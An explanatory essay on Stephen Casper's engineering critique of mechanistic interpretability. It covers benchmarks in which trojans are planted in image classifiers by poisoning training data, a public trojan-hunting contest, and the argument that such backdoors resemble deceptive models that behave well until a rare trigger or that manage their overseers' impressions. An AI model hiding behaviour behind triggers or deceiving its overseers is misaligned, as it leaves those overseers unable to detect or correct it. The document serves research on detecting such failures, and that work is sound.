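# Stephen Casper's engineering critique of mechanistic interpretability

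## What Casper means by a useful interpretability tool

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out the computations inside it. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, argued in twelve blog posts that this field, and interpretability research more widely, had produced very little that an engineer would choose to use. He called the series the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) and added three posts in May 2024, October 2024 and March 2025.

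A neural network consists of layers of simple units, often called neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers from units before it by stored weights, adds them up and passes on the result. An image classifier takes in pixels and produces a score for each possible label, such as "bullfrog" or "spoon". The numbers that the units produce in between are its internal activity. Training sets the weights automatically, and nobody writes down what any unit is for, so engineers can read every number in a network and still not know why it labels a picture "spoon". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often look for circuits. A circuit is a group of connected units that they believe performs one identifiable task, such as detecting dogs' heads.

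People concerned with AI safety took up interpretability because the usual check on a network, its score on a set of test examples, can miss a lot. A network can score well by relying on a bias that the test examples share, or fail later on inputs unlike any of them. In the worst case, a model behaves well only while it is being tested. In the opening post, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*, published on 9 February 2023, Casper traced the safety community's interest to the online journal Distill in 2017. He also described a surge in 2022, when companies and research groups such as Anthropic and Redwood Research were assigning people to work on interpretability. A dataset of interpretability papers already had 5,199 entries.

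Casper himself works on interpretability, as well as on adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. In 2022 he, first author Tilman Räuker and two others published *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works on the inner structure of networks. He also co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) with Sharkey, Chughtai and others. The twelve posts begin with interpretability in general, go on to the safety community's work and its blind spots, and end with an agenda and a summary. In the first post, he writes that interpretability research "is not very productive", a line he admits is bait, but he also calls purely exploratory work good and necessary. Casper told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that he wants a mix of basic science and engineering. He thought most safety-minded interpretability work was closer to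 basic science, so he was arguing for more engineering.

### One scale for hard and easy methods

Casper builds a parable on a 2015 incident in which Google's photo software labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Alice, a brilliant mechanistic researcher, studies the model, finds neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces, and writes a paper with five kinds of evidence for her account. When somebody edits the model as her account suggests, it starts labelling gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks through the training pictures, notices how few Black people are in them, and suggests adding more pictures of Black people and training again. That mostly fixes the problem.

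For Casper, a method isn't better because it is difficult or interesting. A new tool has to beat a baseline, meaning a simpler or more usual method, and Bob's method is the baseline for Alice's. Casper goes further and says that engineers don't need the term "interpretability". A test score, a remark about a skewed dataset and a painstaking account of a circuit are all statements about a model, and he would judge each by what it lets someone do.

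The parable shows why someone has to compare the two approaches, but it can't show that Bob's usually wins, because Casper wrote the ending. A commenter pointed out that Google's own fix, at least as of 2018, was to stop the software from labelling anything a gorilla, which is cruder than either approach in the parable.

### What counts as evidence

Casper sorts the ways of evaluating an interpretation into three kinds and illustrates them with one example. A researcher has a tool that draws the picture to which a given neuron responds most strongly, and for one neuron the picture looks like dogs. If she concludes from the picture alone that this is a dog neuron, she is relying on intuition. If she runs photographs through the network and finds that the neuron responds more to dogs than to other things, she has tested a prediction. Casper still calls this test weak and ad hoc, because she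 picked it herself and a neuron can respond to dogs while doing something much more complicated. If she deletes the neuron and the network can no longer recognise dogs, even dogs unlike those it trained on, but otherwise works as before, she has shown something an engineer would care about.

To assess the field, Casper looked at every paper with "interpretability" in its title at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference. He judged that none of the four had an evaluation an engineer would find compelling. The sample was small, and one of the papers was about logic and decision trees rather than neural networks. Casper also included a 2021 paper of his own among his examples of weak evaluation.

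His term for a test of practical use is an engineering-relevant task, and he recognises three:

- **Predicting** how a system will handle inputs nobody has tried. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, used one tool to discover that a picture of a cat, pasted into a photograph of a photocopier, can make a classifier see a printer.
- **Controlling** the system by editing it, as with the dog neuron, without breaking anything else.
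- **Replacing** the system with something simpler. If a researcher could extract from a loan-screening network a short decision tree that gave the same answers, the bank could run the tree and throw the network away.

In each case the tool also has to compete with other ways of doing the job.

Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood Research, replied under the first post that researchers may have a sound plan in which the useful tool comes last, after several components that don't exist yet. Casper found this plausible but knew of nobody who had written such a plan out. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, offered an example: people have to understand superposition, the way a network stores many concepts in overlapping sets of neurons, before they can really trace circuits in language models. Greenblatt was more worried about people with only a rough idea that this kind of work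 must help, because they can't tell whether it is going well. Casper's standard is unfair to a good long-range plan, which gets no credit until its last component is finished. But it may be the only feedback available for work based on a hunch, and Casper told Filan that he stresses applications partly because it is hard to know without them whether the field is making progress.

In October 2024 he spread the same idea over five tiers of rigour:

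1. Pontification: researchers look at their results and assert an interpretation.
2. Basic science: they use the interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and it comes true.
3. Streetlight or toy demonstration: they do something useful, but on a problem simple enough that a person could write down the solution, or on a case they chose because they knew the method worked there.
4. Useful engineering: they do a useful job better than other methods can, or one that other methods can't do at all.
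5. Net safety benefit: the tool does more to reduce the risks of AI than to make AI more powerful.

At the time, he placed several recent demonstrations high in tier 3. He thought a 2023 study in which expert chess players learned new ideas drawn from inside the program AlphaZero had just reached tier 4, and he put nothing in tier 5.

A tool can outperform the alternatives in every tier 4 comparison and still fail tier 5. A method that reveals why a model is bad at arithmetic helps its owner build a stronger model as readily as a safer one. The outcome depends on who has the method and what they want, which no benchmark of the tool can measure. Casper expects interpretability to favour defenders, because removing an ability from a model should be easier than adding one. But he has little confidence that the leading AI companies will use it only for good, and he thinks outsiders see too little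 of what they do to check. He writes that if interpretability never produces a net benefit, the whole effort will have been a waste from the standpoint of safety. He had been less worried in February 2023, when a commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked him about misuse. Casper replied that the risks were probably lower than those of training models on human feedback, and that he mostly had fairly simple debugging in mind.

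### The trojan benchmark

Interpretations are hard to test because nobody knows the right answer. Casper, Li and colleagues got round this by planting trojans in networks. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Whoever planted it can check whether a tool's findings are right, and an ordinary test set won't expose it unless the set happens to contain the trigger.

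Casper and colleagues took ResNet-50, a standard classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection, and planted twelve trojans by poisoning its data. They altered or relabelled a small share of the training images and trained the network for two more passes through the set. The trojans came in three types, with four of each:

| Type | How the team planted it | Example | Success on new images |
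|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Pasted a small picture into 1 image in 3,000 | A smiley emoji makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | Redrew 1 image in 3,000 in another texture | Elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | Relabelled about 1 image in 1,500 that already contained some object | A fork gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

Half of the patches and styles worked on any photograph, and the other half each worked on only one category. For example, a strawberry patch made the network label a red wolf as a goose but didn't affect pictures of other things. The poisoning reduced the network's accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points.

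The team tried sixteen saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to the network's answer. The task was much easier for these tools because the team gave them images that already contained the patch, so they only had to locate it. Most still struggled to beat an edge detector, a trivial program that outlines whatever is in the picture without using the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn and records how the answer changes, consistently beat the edge detector.

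Feature synthesis tools don't need such images. They construct a picture that pushes the network towards a chosen answer, and researchers hope that a picture made to elicit "cicada" will contain something fork-like. The team tested seven existing tools and two of their own, keeping the ten best pictures per trojan from each. They surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the output of a single tool, and the tenth saw the output of all nine. For each trojan, the subjects picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would score 12.5 percent.

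The best single tool led people to the right answer 49 percent of the time. The most successful tools were an attack method from an earlier paper of Casper's, which uses an image generator to make adversarial patches, and the two new variants of it. Neither TABOR, a tool designed to recover trojans, nor one common form of feature visualisation showed convincing success. People did best when they saw all nine sets of pictures, though not by a statistically significant margin. None of the methods worked on the style trojans.

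These scores are probably a lower bound, because the subjects had no idea how the tools worked. Casper told Filan about a picture of a fork that looked rather like spaghetti in front of grey stripes. People answered "bowl", but he thought that someone used to such images would have noticed the stripes and said "fork".

None of the nine tools in the test traces a circuit, which matters more for the wider argument. Casper explains that these were the only tools he knew of that were suited to the task. The closest to mechanistic work was drawing pictures for neurons inside the network, which helped less than drawing them for the output. This counts against studying neurons one at a time, but it is very little evidence about circuit analysis.

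Bob would also have had an easier time than the survey subjects. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so one in 1,500 is about 850 photographs with forks in them, all labelled "cicada", and anyone with the training data could find them by scrolling through it. Casper and colleagues exclude this method by assuming that the engineer has no data containing the trigger. The assumption is reasonable for a bug that nobody foresaw, but it means that the synthesis tools are compared only with one another and with chance, not with the simple method that won in the parable.

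### The 2024 competition

A benchmark needs outside entrants if the organisers' own tools come top. Between September 2023 and March 2024, Casper's group ran a public contest on the same network for SaTML, a machine learning conference. The contest offered $4,000 for beating 49 percent with a new method, and $1,000 for each of four extra natural-feature trojans whose triggers the group had kept secret, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page.

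*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four entries that competed for the record. Jieun Yun's team broke the record with a refined version of the image-generator method. The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Yun's team and Angus Nicolson of Oxford identified all four, two other entries identified three, and one that used a tool from Casper's earlier work identified only the spoon.

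Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, turns a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the network's internal activity, then measures how sensitive the score for a category such as "drum" is to movement in that direction. To pick out suspicious words, Nicolson took the same measurements on a clean ImageNet classifier and kept the concepts that affected only the trojaned network's scores. Yun's team also compared the trojaned network with a clean one. The rules allowed any means of finding the secret triggers, but an engineer with a faulty model seldom has a clean version to compare it with.

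Across the original paper and the contest, several methods helped people find every patch and natural-feature trojan, but no one found the style trojans. Trojan hunting has since spread to other kinds of network. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a 2025 contest to find trojans in models that forecast time series.

### Whether a trojan resembles a deceptive model

Casper also makes the larger claim that finding a trojan is technically close to finding deceptive misalignment. In the standard account, from Evan Hubinger and colleagues in 2019, a deceptive model has an aim of its own, understands that its trainers would change it if they knew, and behaves as they want until it no longer has to. Paul Christiano gives the example of a model that behaves perfectly until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a number so hard to factor that no test during training could trigger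 the bad behavior.

Casper argues that an engineer examining a finished model need not care whether it means to deceive anyone. The engineer's problem is bad behaviour behind a trigger that is hard to come across in development, which also describes a trojan. He told Filan that the remaining differences between deceptive models and trojans are mostly practical. Hilton (2024) also uses the comparison in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, applying it to a system that pays attention to whether it is still in training.

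Steiner made the most detailed case against it. In the benchmark, the organisers specify which answer is corrupt before any tool is run, so a tool draws pictures for "cicada" because they have said that something is wrong with "cicada". To give a tool the same help with a deceptive model, someone would have to describe in advance what betrayal looks like. Casper agreed and said this might be the most important part of the problem, though he counts it as specifying what people want from a model rather than diagnosing one. Steiner also doubted that deception needs a trigger. A model might manage its overseers' impressions all along, helping or cheating depending on which looks better to them, with no sudden switch. Casper agreed with this too and amended his post.

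A poisoned dataset also tends to leave an unusually strong link between trigger and response, whereas deception would grow out of the same reasoning the model uses for everything else. Casper knew of this difficulty. Emily Wenger and colleagues had shown in 2022 that trojans planted by relabelling alone could evade a number of detectors, and Casper's team used a similar technique for the fork and the other natural features, which some tools found anyway. Casper and colleagues still concede that trojans may be much easier to find than real bugs. A person can also recognise a fork in a picture, but it's hard to imagine how a tool could depict a condition such as "nobody is checking any more".

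These objections mostly hold against the benchmark as practice for catching deception. They are weaker against it as what *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* called "a basic sanity check". If a tool meant for finding hidden triggers can't recover a smiley face even when given the label to investigate, there is little reason to trust it to detect deception.

When Filan asked why he had picked trojans, Casper said that the right answer is known, that trojans are convenient to work with, and that they resemble everyday faults, such as a classifier that has learned to associate tennis balls with dogs. He also said that synthesis tools would probably miss the most insidious failures. Their searches are far from exhaustive, and the tools that produce the clearest pictures use generators trained on ordinary images, which may be little better than a dataset for finding anything strange.

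For those failures, Casper named only two candidate methods, both of which work on a model's internals, and mechanistic interpretability was one of them. Filan warned that access to the weights doesn't guarantee finding a backdoor, citing a result that someone can plant one in a two-layer network so that detecting it is as hard as a difficult problem in graph theory. Casper's other candidate was latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well while its internal activity is disturbed in the most harmful direction that can be found. This doesn't require finding the trigger. If the trigger is the factors of RSA-2048, for example, making the model hallucinate that it has seen them should be much easier than factoring the number.

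## The argument against toy problems and hand analysis

Casper doubts that mechanistic interpretability is getting much closer to finding such hidden failures. In the sixth post of his series, he makes four criticisms of the mechanistic work that AI safety researchers had done by early 2023:

1. Researchers cherry-pick their results. His main example is a 2017 article by Chris Olah and colleagues about drawing pictures of what neurons respond to.
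2. They study toy problems. Neel Nanda and colleagues, for instance, explained how a very small network does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.
3. Their methods don't scale, because experts do the work by hand. Nick Cammarata and colleagues made a case about curve-detecting neurons in 2020 that Casper found almost impossible to doubt, but all that effort went into the simple job of detecting curves.
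4. They haven't produced tools that compete with other methods. Kevin Wang and colleagues came closest in 2022, when they found a circuit that GPT-2 uses to work out which of two people a sentence is about to name. Deleting it made the model worse at the task, though it didn't account for everything.

Casper doesn't think that every criticism applies to every paper. He also calls this research valuable and says it shaped his own thinking.

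### Cherry-picked pictures

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start from an image and repeatedly adjust its pixels to make a chosen neuron respond more strongly. This alone produces noisy patterns, so they add constraints that keep the image looking natural. The images they chose to print are easy to describe, but images picked at random are usually much less clear. Casper, who often works with such images, invited readers to look at a random selection from a public collection.

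One neuron that Olah and colleagues studied seems to respond to two kinds of animal face and also to cars. Casper thinks this is a great hypothesis, but the generated pictures don't establish that the neuron does nothing else. Olah and colleagues also checked these pictures against photographs that excite the same neurons, and Casper asks why not just use the photographs.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski et al., 2020) compared synthetic images with ordinary photographs as explanations of what excites part of a network. People saw examples of one kind or the other and predicted the network part's response to new images. With synthetic images, they were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With photographs, they were more accurate, faster and more confident.

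A commenter replied that Olah and colleagues had already explained why photographs aren't enough. If a neuron responds to photographs of dogs on grass, they may not reveal whether the dog or the grass matters, whereas a synthetic picture, built from scratch, should contain only what causes the response. Casper agreed that synthetic pictures can add something, but he wanted them tested on a task. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) describes such a test, in which people had to say which of two covered patches in an image would change a neuron's response more. They were right 68 percent of the time with synthetic pictures and 60 percent with no pictures. Photographs helped about as much as synthetic pictures.

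These experiments support Casper's point about baselines better than his point about cherry-picking. Borowski and colleagues found that photographs outperformed synthetic pictures whether the experimenters chose the synthetic ones by hand or at random, so cherry-picking doesn't explain the result.

Casper has a similar worry about circuits. A large network contains so many possible subnetworks that anyone who looks through enough of them will find a few that seem to have a clear interpretation. In 2020, Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues took a randomly weighted network, removed the weights that hurt performance, and were left with a subnetwork that did the task. A circuit that works in isolation therefore may not do the same job inside the whole network.

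### Do toy problems tell us anything about real ones?

Casper's argument about toy problems has four steps:

1. The tasks in these papers have solutions that a person can easily guess.
2. Engineers use neural networks for problems where nobody can write down the solution.
3. Dangerous failures in advanced systems therefore won't have trivial mechanisms.
4. Success on toy tasks therefore says little about whether a method could find those failures.

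Casper is mostly right that the tasks are easy, but a network can solve an easy task in an unexpected way. Modular addition is simple to program, yet Nanda and colleagues found that their network did it by converting the numbers to sines and cosines and combining them with trigonometric identities, a method few people would have guessed.

Casper is also right that people use networks for problems they can't solve by writing a program themselves, but a hard problem can have easy parts. Nobody can write a program that recognises dogs as well as a good classifier does, yet the classifier may begin by detecting curves, and people can write curve detectors. If large networks consist mostly of parts like this, which Casper doesn't rule out, studying the parts is a sensible way to begin.

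The step about dangerous failures is the weakest, because a complicated system can fail for a simple reason. The photo software in Casper's own parable went wrong because of a gap in its training data. Mechanistic researchers may still have simple failures to find after simpler methods have been tried, because a simple failure can be hard to trigger. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of a huge number, the mechanism that checks for them might be quite small.

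A commenter pointed out that toy problems in science have often led to theories that helped with real ones. Casper did not dispute this in general, but he replied that toy problems in mechanistic interpretability may be fundamentally easier than real ones, and that six years of work on circuits had shown no clear trend towards competitive engineering.

At least one finding from toy models has carried over to larger ones. Researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads" in very small language models. These components look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came after it. The researchers later found similar heads in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, says the discovery also led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to the usual kind of language model. This is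 a success for work that began with toy models, though it didn't involve finding a dangerous failure.

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between interpretability researchers, contains a better reason for doubt. Researchers can measure an explanation by substituting it for part of a model and checking how much of the model's performance remains. On this kind of scale, GPT-2 small, a weak early model, already achieves most of GPT-4's performance. An explanation that recovered 90 percent of GPT-4's performance might therefore cover only what a harmless model could also do. One participant roughly calculated that an explanation would need to recover about 99 percent. Another thought this too strict, because the differences that matter for safety may lie in a few crucial places. This worry applies if dangerous mechanisms contribute very little to ordinary performance, even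 if they are simple, whereas Casper's argument depends on their being complicated.

Samuel Marks, another interpretability researcher, defends some toy problems. In an August 2024 talk, he urged researchers to choose a goal unrelated to interpretability, such as making a model more honest, and to beat every other method that has the same information. He thinks an illusory insight would probably fail when somebody tried to use it, so solving even a toy problem that no one else can solve is good evidence that the insight is real.

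Marks's own example was a classifier trained to guess people's professions from their biographies, using data in which profession and gender always went together. He and his colleagues found the parts of the model that seemed related to gender and removed them. He later learned that deleting gendered words from the biographies worked about as well, and he now worries that his method is a fancy way of doing the same thing. Under his rule, a toy problem can be as artificial as you like, as long as other methods fail at it.

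Casper documents that toy work was common and that the papers he criticised didn't explain their choice of tasks. When he asked the people who had found a neuron for choosing between "a" and "an", they said it was the first thing they had looked at, during a 48-hour hackathon. That answer is innocent, but without it readers couldn't have known whether the team had tried many tasks and written up only the one that worked.

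He also makes the stronger claim that accepting cherry-picked results steers the field towards methods that look good in the best case. He doesn't compare how toy and harder projects fare with reviewers, funders or employers, which he would have to do to show that the field rewards toy work. People in a small, young field might well start with easy problems even if nobody rewarded them for it.

### Why hypotheses are hard to generate

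Casper divides mechanistic interpretability into thinking up hypotheses about what a network computes and testing them. He is fairly optimistic about testing, especially about causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research that replaces some of the network's internal activity with activity from other inputs that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right. If the network's answers change, something is wrong with the hypothesis.

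Thinking up the hypothesis is the hard part. In his fifth post, Casper compares it to three established problems in computer science:

- Program synthesis, if the researcher works from a description of the task.
- Program induction, if she works from examples of inputs and outputs.
- Translation between programming languages, if she works from the network's internals.

All three are difficult to do at scale. Toy problems let researchers avoid them, because someone who already knows how to do a task has a hypothesis before examining the network. In a comment, Casper blamed a lot of unproductive toy work on the safety community's failure to see this.

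Filan objected that interpretability researchers have an advantage over people writing a program from scratch, since they have the weights and in some sense know exactly how the network works. He also mentioned type checkers, which catch certain errors in code without explaining all of it. Casper liked the idea of similar tools that flag suspicious parts of a network, though he knew of no good examples. He agreed that having the weights would help in practice, but didn't think it overcame the theoretical limits. One of these is Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding whether an arbitrary program has some interesting behaviour. A tool could still work on most programs that people care about.

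Part of Casper's comparison is out of date. In 2023 he could point to language models' limited success at translating code, but they now do this routinely. A network's weights are still much harder to read than source code.

Casper concluded that automation was the only hope for making mechanistic interpretability practical at scale. A commenter thought this was too strict a requirement, because human ideas are so useful. He suggested that human labour should instead grow very slowly with the size of the network, for instance with its logarithm. A network with a trillion weights would then take only twice as much work as one with a million. This seems a better target, since it allows for human ideas but rules out methods that need a person to inspect every neuron.

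### The 2023 challenges

Researchers usually choose their own tasks, so Casper also set two problems for them. For each, he invented a secret rule, trained a small network on labels that followed it, and asked people to recover the rule from the network. One problem used images and the other used pairs of numbers. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked on both at a hackathon, spending about 24 working hours on each, plus a few more days on tests and writing up.

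The image network sorted MNIST pictures, which are small scans of handwritten digits, into two classes. In *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) describe how they worked out what it was doing:

1. They plotted the activity of a late layer of 200 neurons in two dimensions. The images formed a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along both arms.
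2. They drew feature visualisations for all 200 neurons. Many looked like a "1" or like the negative of a "1".
3. Casper had supplied a picture of a "1" as a hint. It sat at the far end of one arm, and its negative matched the direction of the other.
4. By trial and error, they found a formula for similarity to the "1" that agreed with the network on 96.2 percent of images. Images very similar to the "1" or to its negative went into class 1, and the rest into class 0.

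They then tested this account. Disabling the 48 neurons that detected a "1" reduced the network to guessing on images similar to a "1" and hardly affected its performance on images similar to the negative. Disabling the 31 neurons for the negative had the opposite effect. Under causal scrubbing, 93 to 94 percent of the network's answers stayed the same.

Casper's actual rule used distance from the same "1", adding up the differences in brightness at every pixel. Images at a small or large distance went into class 1, and those at a medium distance into class 0. This is almost the same as their formula. Let *x* be the brightness of a pixel in the image, from 0 to 1, and *c* its brightness in the "1". If every *c* is exactly 0 or 1, then

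Σ|*x* − *c*| = Σ*c* − 2Σ*x*(*c* − ½).

The first term on the right is constant, and the sum in the second term is the similarity score they used. The two rules differ only because the scanned "1" has some grey pixels.

In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper (2023) called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn named feature visualisation, which Casper had criticised, as one of their two most useful tools. Casper regretted the hint, because someone else had used it to find the rule just by playing with the model. He was confident that the pair would have succeeded without it, but it contained a large part of the hypothesis, and he had argued that finding the hypothesis was the hard part.

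The other network was a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It took two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and output 0 or 1. Casper's rule combined several inequalities with a remainder after division by eight. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't recover the rule, and they argue in their follow-up post that nobody could, because the network had never learned it.

They found that the network added a stored value for one number to a stored value for the other, did the same with a second set of values, and answered 1 if both totals were high enough. It had essentially memorised which regions of the grid of number pairs were labelled 1 and filled in the gaps from neighbouring points. When they scrambled everything that should not have mattered if this account was right, the network still labelled 94.1 percent of pairs correctly.

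Casper declared the challenge solved, with a caveat. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't see the missing rule as a loss, because their goal was to understand the network, and they mostly had. Casper agreed up to a point, but he took the result as a warning against assuming that networks contain neat programs. If networks mostly interpolate between examples, he expects little progress from attempts to thoroughly understand large ones. One small network with a deliberately messy rule is weak evidence for that, though he also cites theoretical work. The result also complicates his comparison with program synthesis, because there may be no program to recover.

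*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2* disagrees that the transformer only memorised. In a grid of the correct answers under Casper's rule, every row follows one of six patterns, such as all 1s, or 0s followed by 1s. The author thinks the network learns these patterns reasonably well but learns only roughly where a row switches between 0s and 1s, so it still makes mistakes in some rows. Four deliberately chosen neurons, out of 1,024 in one layer, were enough to reproduce 98.7 percent of the network's answers. The author isn't certain this account is correct, and Casper remarked that the two analyses gave fairly different pictures of the same process. Both match the network's answers very well, so a high score doesn't settle which one is right, and testing hypotheses may be harder than Casper thought.

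Because Casper chose the tasks, these results are good evidence that mechanistic methods can work on problems their users didn't pick. They provide little evidence about whether the methods scale, and he called both challenges "completely toy". A commenter defended toy problems because they take few resources, are accessible and help isolate one difficulty at a time, and argued that researchers can always discard the solutions that don't scale.

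### Exploration and full understanding

In his sixth post, Casper says that exploratory work, including work on toy models, is good and should remain a priority, but also that automating hypothesis generation is the only type of mechanistic work that safety researchers should prioritise for now. These claims conflict as written. He probably means that exploration should continue without taking up most of the field's effort, and that automation should get more. Even so, "only" is too strong, because anyone building an automated tool needs to check it on networks that people already understand, and that understanding comes from hand analysis.

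Casper does ask exploratory researchers to explain how their work could plausibly become practical. Three months later, Olah (2023) gave such an explanation in *Interpretability Dreams*. Anthropic was focusing on superposition, the overlapping storage of concepts, as a foundational problem, and hoped that solving it would allow the work to extend to larger models.

Some researchers still want a complete explanation of how networks work. Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, argues that people have declared this project dead too soon, and that researchers are finding circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful to the network. One practical reason he gives is that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. This could justify work that has no immediate use, but it doesn't show how long engineers should wait for results.

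Potts defends theory more broadly. He compares doing AI without it to doing epidemiology without genetics, and notes that people considered number theory irrelevant until modern encryption. But some fields that people called irrelevant must have stayed irrelevant, so examples like this don't show how likely interpretability is to prove useful. Like Casper, Potts wants researchers to study problems that matter, rather than only toy ones chosen to show off a method in the hope that someone else will find a use for it.

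### Circuit tracing and automated analysis

Anthropic's work on circuit tracing, published in March 2025, largely answers the complaint about small models, because the researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. According to EA Crux Project's *Mechanistic Interpretability*, they built a replacement model with fewer active parts, which made the circuits easier to interpret, and used graphs to trace how these parts influence one another. They found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans some words in advance.

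Software can build such a graph, but people still have to interpret it. Anthropic said at the time that this took a few hours even for prompts of tens of words. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it doesn't explain how the model behaves in general. Circuit tracing has therefore done more to extend analysis to larger models than to reduce the human labour involved.

Other researchers are also trying to automate interpretation. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its internal activity, passing the information through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. More data and computing power should improve the assistant, which isn't true of an expert studying neurons by hand, but much of the understanding would then be inside another neural network. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Automated interp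 Research Agenda* (2026) is closer to what Casper asked for, with explicit, testable hypotheses about parts of a model, but it is a research plan, not a finished tool.

Shared benchmarks help limit cherry-picking because entrants don't set the tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on one such effort to compare methods for locating circuits in language models.

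Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, says that models such as Claude and Gemini can also carry out interpretability studies themselves when told to, and that the bottleneck is now reviewing and trusting experiments rather than running them. Tan is building a system to check whether an AI researcher followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when repeated, and whether its findings generalise. If Tan is right, automation has made the most progress on the work Casper thought was hardest, and checking, which he thought was tractable, is now the difficult part.

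## Whether interpretability tools have beaten simpler methods

By 2024 much of the field was working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which pick out concepts in a model's internal activity without anyone inspecting neurons one by one. This partly addressed Casper's complaint about hand analysis. Casper could also now make forecasts about a specific method, and other researchers could test it against simpler ones.

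### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores each concept as a pattern of activity across many neurons, called a direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to recover those directions.

At a given layer, the model's activity on one word is a list of numbers, *x*. The SAE processes it in two steps:

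1. It turns *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths, *f*, by multiplying by learned weights, adding learned constants and replacing any negative result with zero.
2. It multiplies each feature's strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results. This gives *x̂*, a reconstruction of *x*.

Training adjusts the weights and directions to make this quantity small:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λΣ*f*ᵢ

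The first term measures reconstruction error. The second grows with the total strength of the features, so the SAE does best when it rebuilds *x* from only a few of them. The number λ sets the weight of the second term. Some later designs keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

An SAE is trained without specifying what its features should mean, so researchers interpret each feature afterwards by reading the passages that activate it. They can also set a feature's strength by hand while the model runs. Anthropic did this in May 2024 with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude began mentioning the bridge in its answers whatever the question was.

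### Ten forecasts

On 5 May 2024, Casper published ten forecasts about Anthropic's next SAE paper, which came out later that month and studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. He judged that the paper did the first three things and none of the others:

| What the paper would do | Probability | Done? |
|---|---|---|
| Have people look at what activates features and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | Yes |
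| Change the model's behaviour by adjusting hand-picked features | 95% | Yes |
| Give a cherry-picked demonstration of some useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tune the model through the SAE and beat standard cheap methods | 20% | No |
| Show that the model loses unwanted abilities when it runs through an SAE whose training data never called on them | 20% | No |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that appeared in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
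| Find and fix a new bug that didn't appear there | 5% | No |
| Use the SAE to detect anomalies without further training | 15% | No |
| Do latent adversarial training on the SAE's features | 10% | No |
| Make arbitrary edits to the model, rather than hand-picked ones | 5% | No |

Casper scored the paper by adding 1 − *p* for each thing it did and subtracting *p* for each thing it didn't do, where *p* was the probability he had given to the paper doing it. The total is the number of things the paper did minus the number he expected, or 3 − 3.74 = −0.74. He concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations.

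A gap of that size shows very little. If the ten items were independent, the total would have a variance of 1.04, the sum of *p*(1 − *p*), and a standard deviation of about 1.02. Even if Casper's probabilities were exactly right, a paper would do three or fewer of the ten things about 43 percent of the time. The actual outcome, in which the first three were done and the other seven were not, was the most likely pattern under his probabilities. The items probably weren't independent either, since a team that compares its tool with one baseline is likely to try others, which would widen the spread. The score also counts an experiment that nobody ran as a failure.

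According to the table, Anthropic had shown that SAE features are interesting, but not that SAEs could do a practical job better than another method.

The Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* allowed another year for eight of the ten to happen. Public work by anyone counted if it was on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. Three of the ten had already happened, so a "yes" required five of the other seven. The market resolved "no" in June 2025, after its creator presumed that those five hadn't happened and invited anyone who disagreed to make the case. Researchers may still have achieved a few of the seven.

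### The charge of safety washing

EIS XIII, Casper's post about the paper, was much harsher than a score of −0.74 justified. He called the experiments brilliant but was starting to wonder whether "safety washing" explained Anthropic's interpretability work better than practical safety did. He meant that the company might be using the research to look good to the public and governments.

Casper objected to broad claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", and to the paper's omission of earlier work on interpretability illusions, in which a neuron's seemingly clear meaning turns out to be wrong. He thought peer review would normally catch such problems, but Anthropic doesn't take part in it. He also disliked the company's publicity, which included a New York Times article on the same day. He cited a policy memo's claim that recent advances had "resolved"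 the black-box problem as an example of the consequences.

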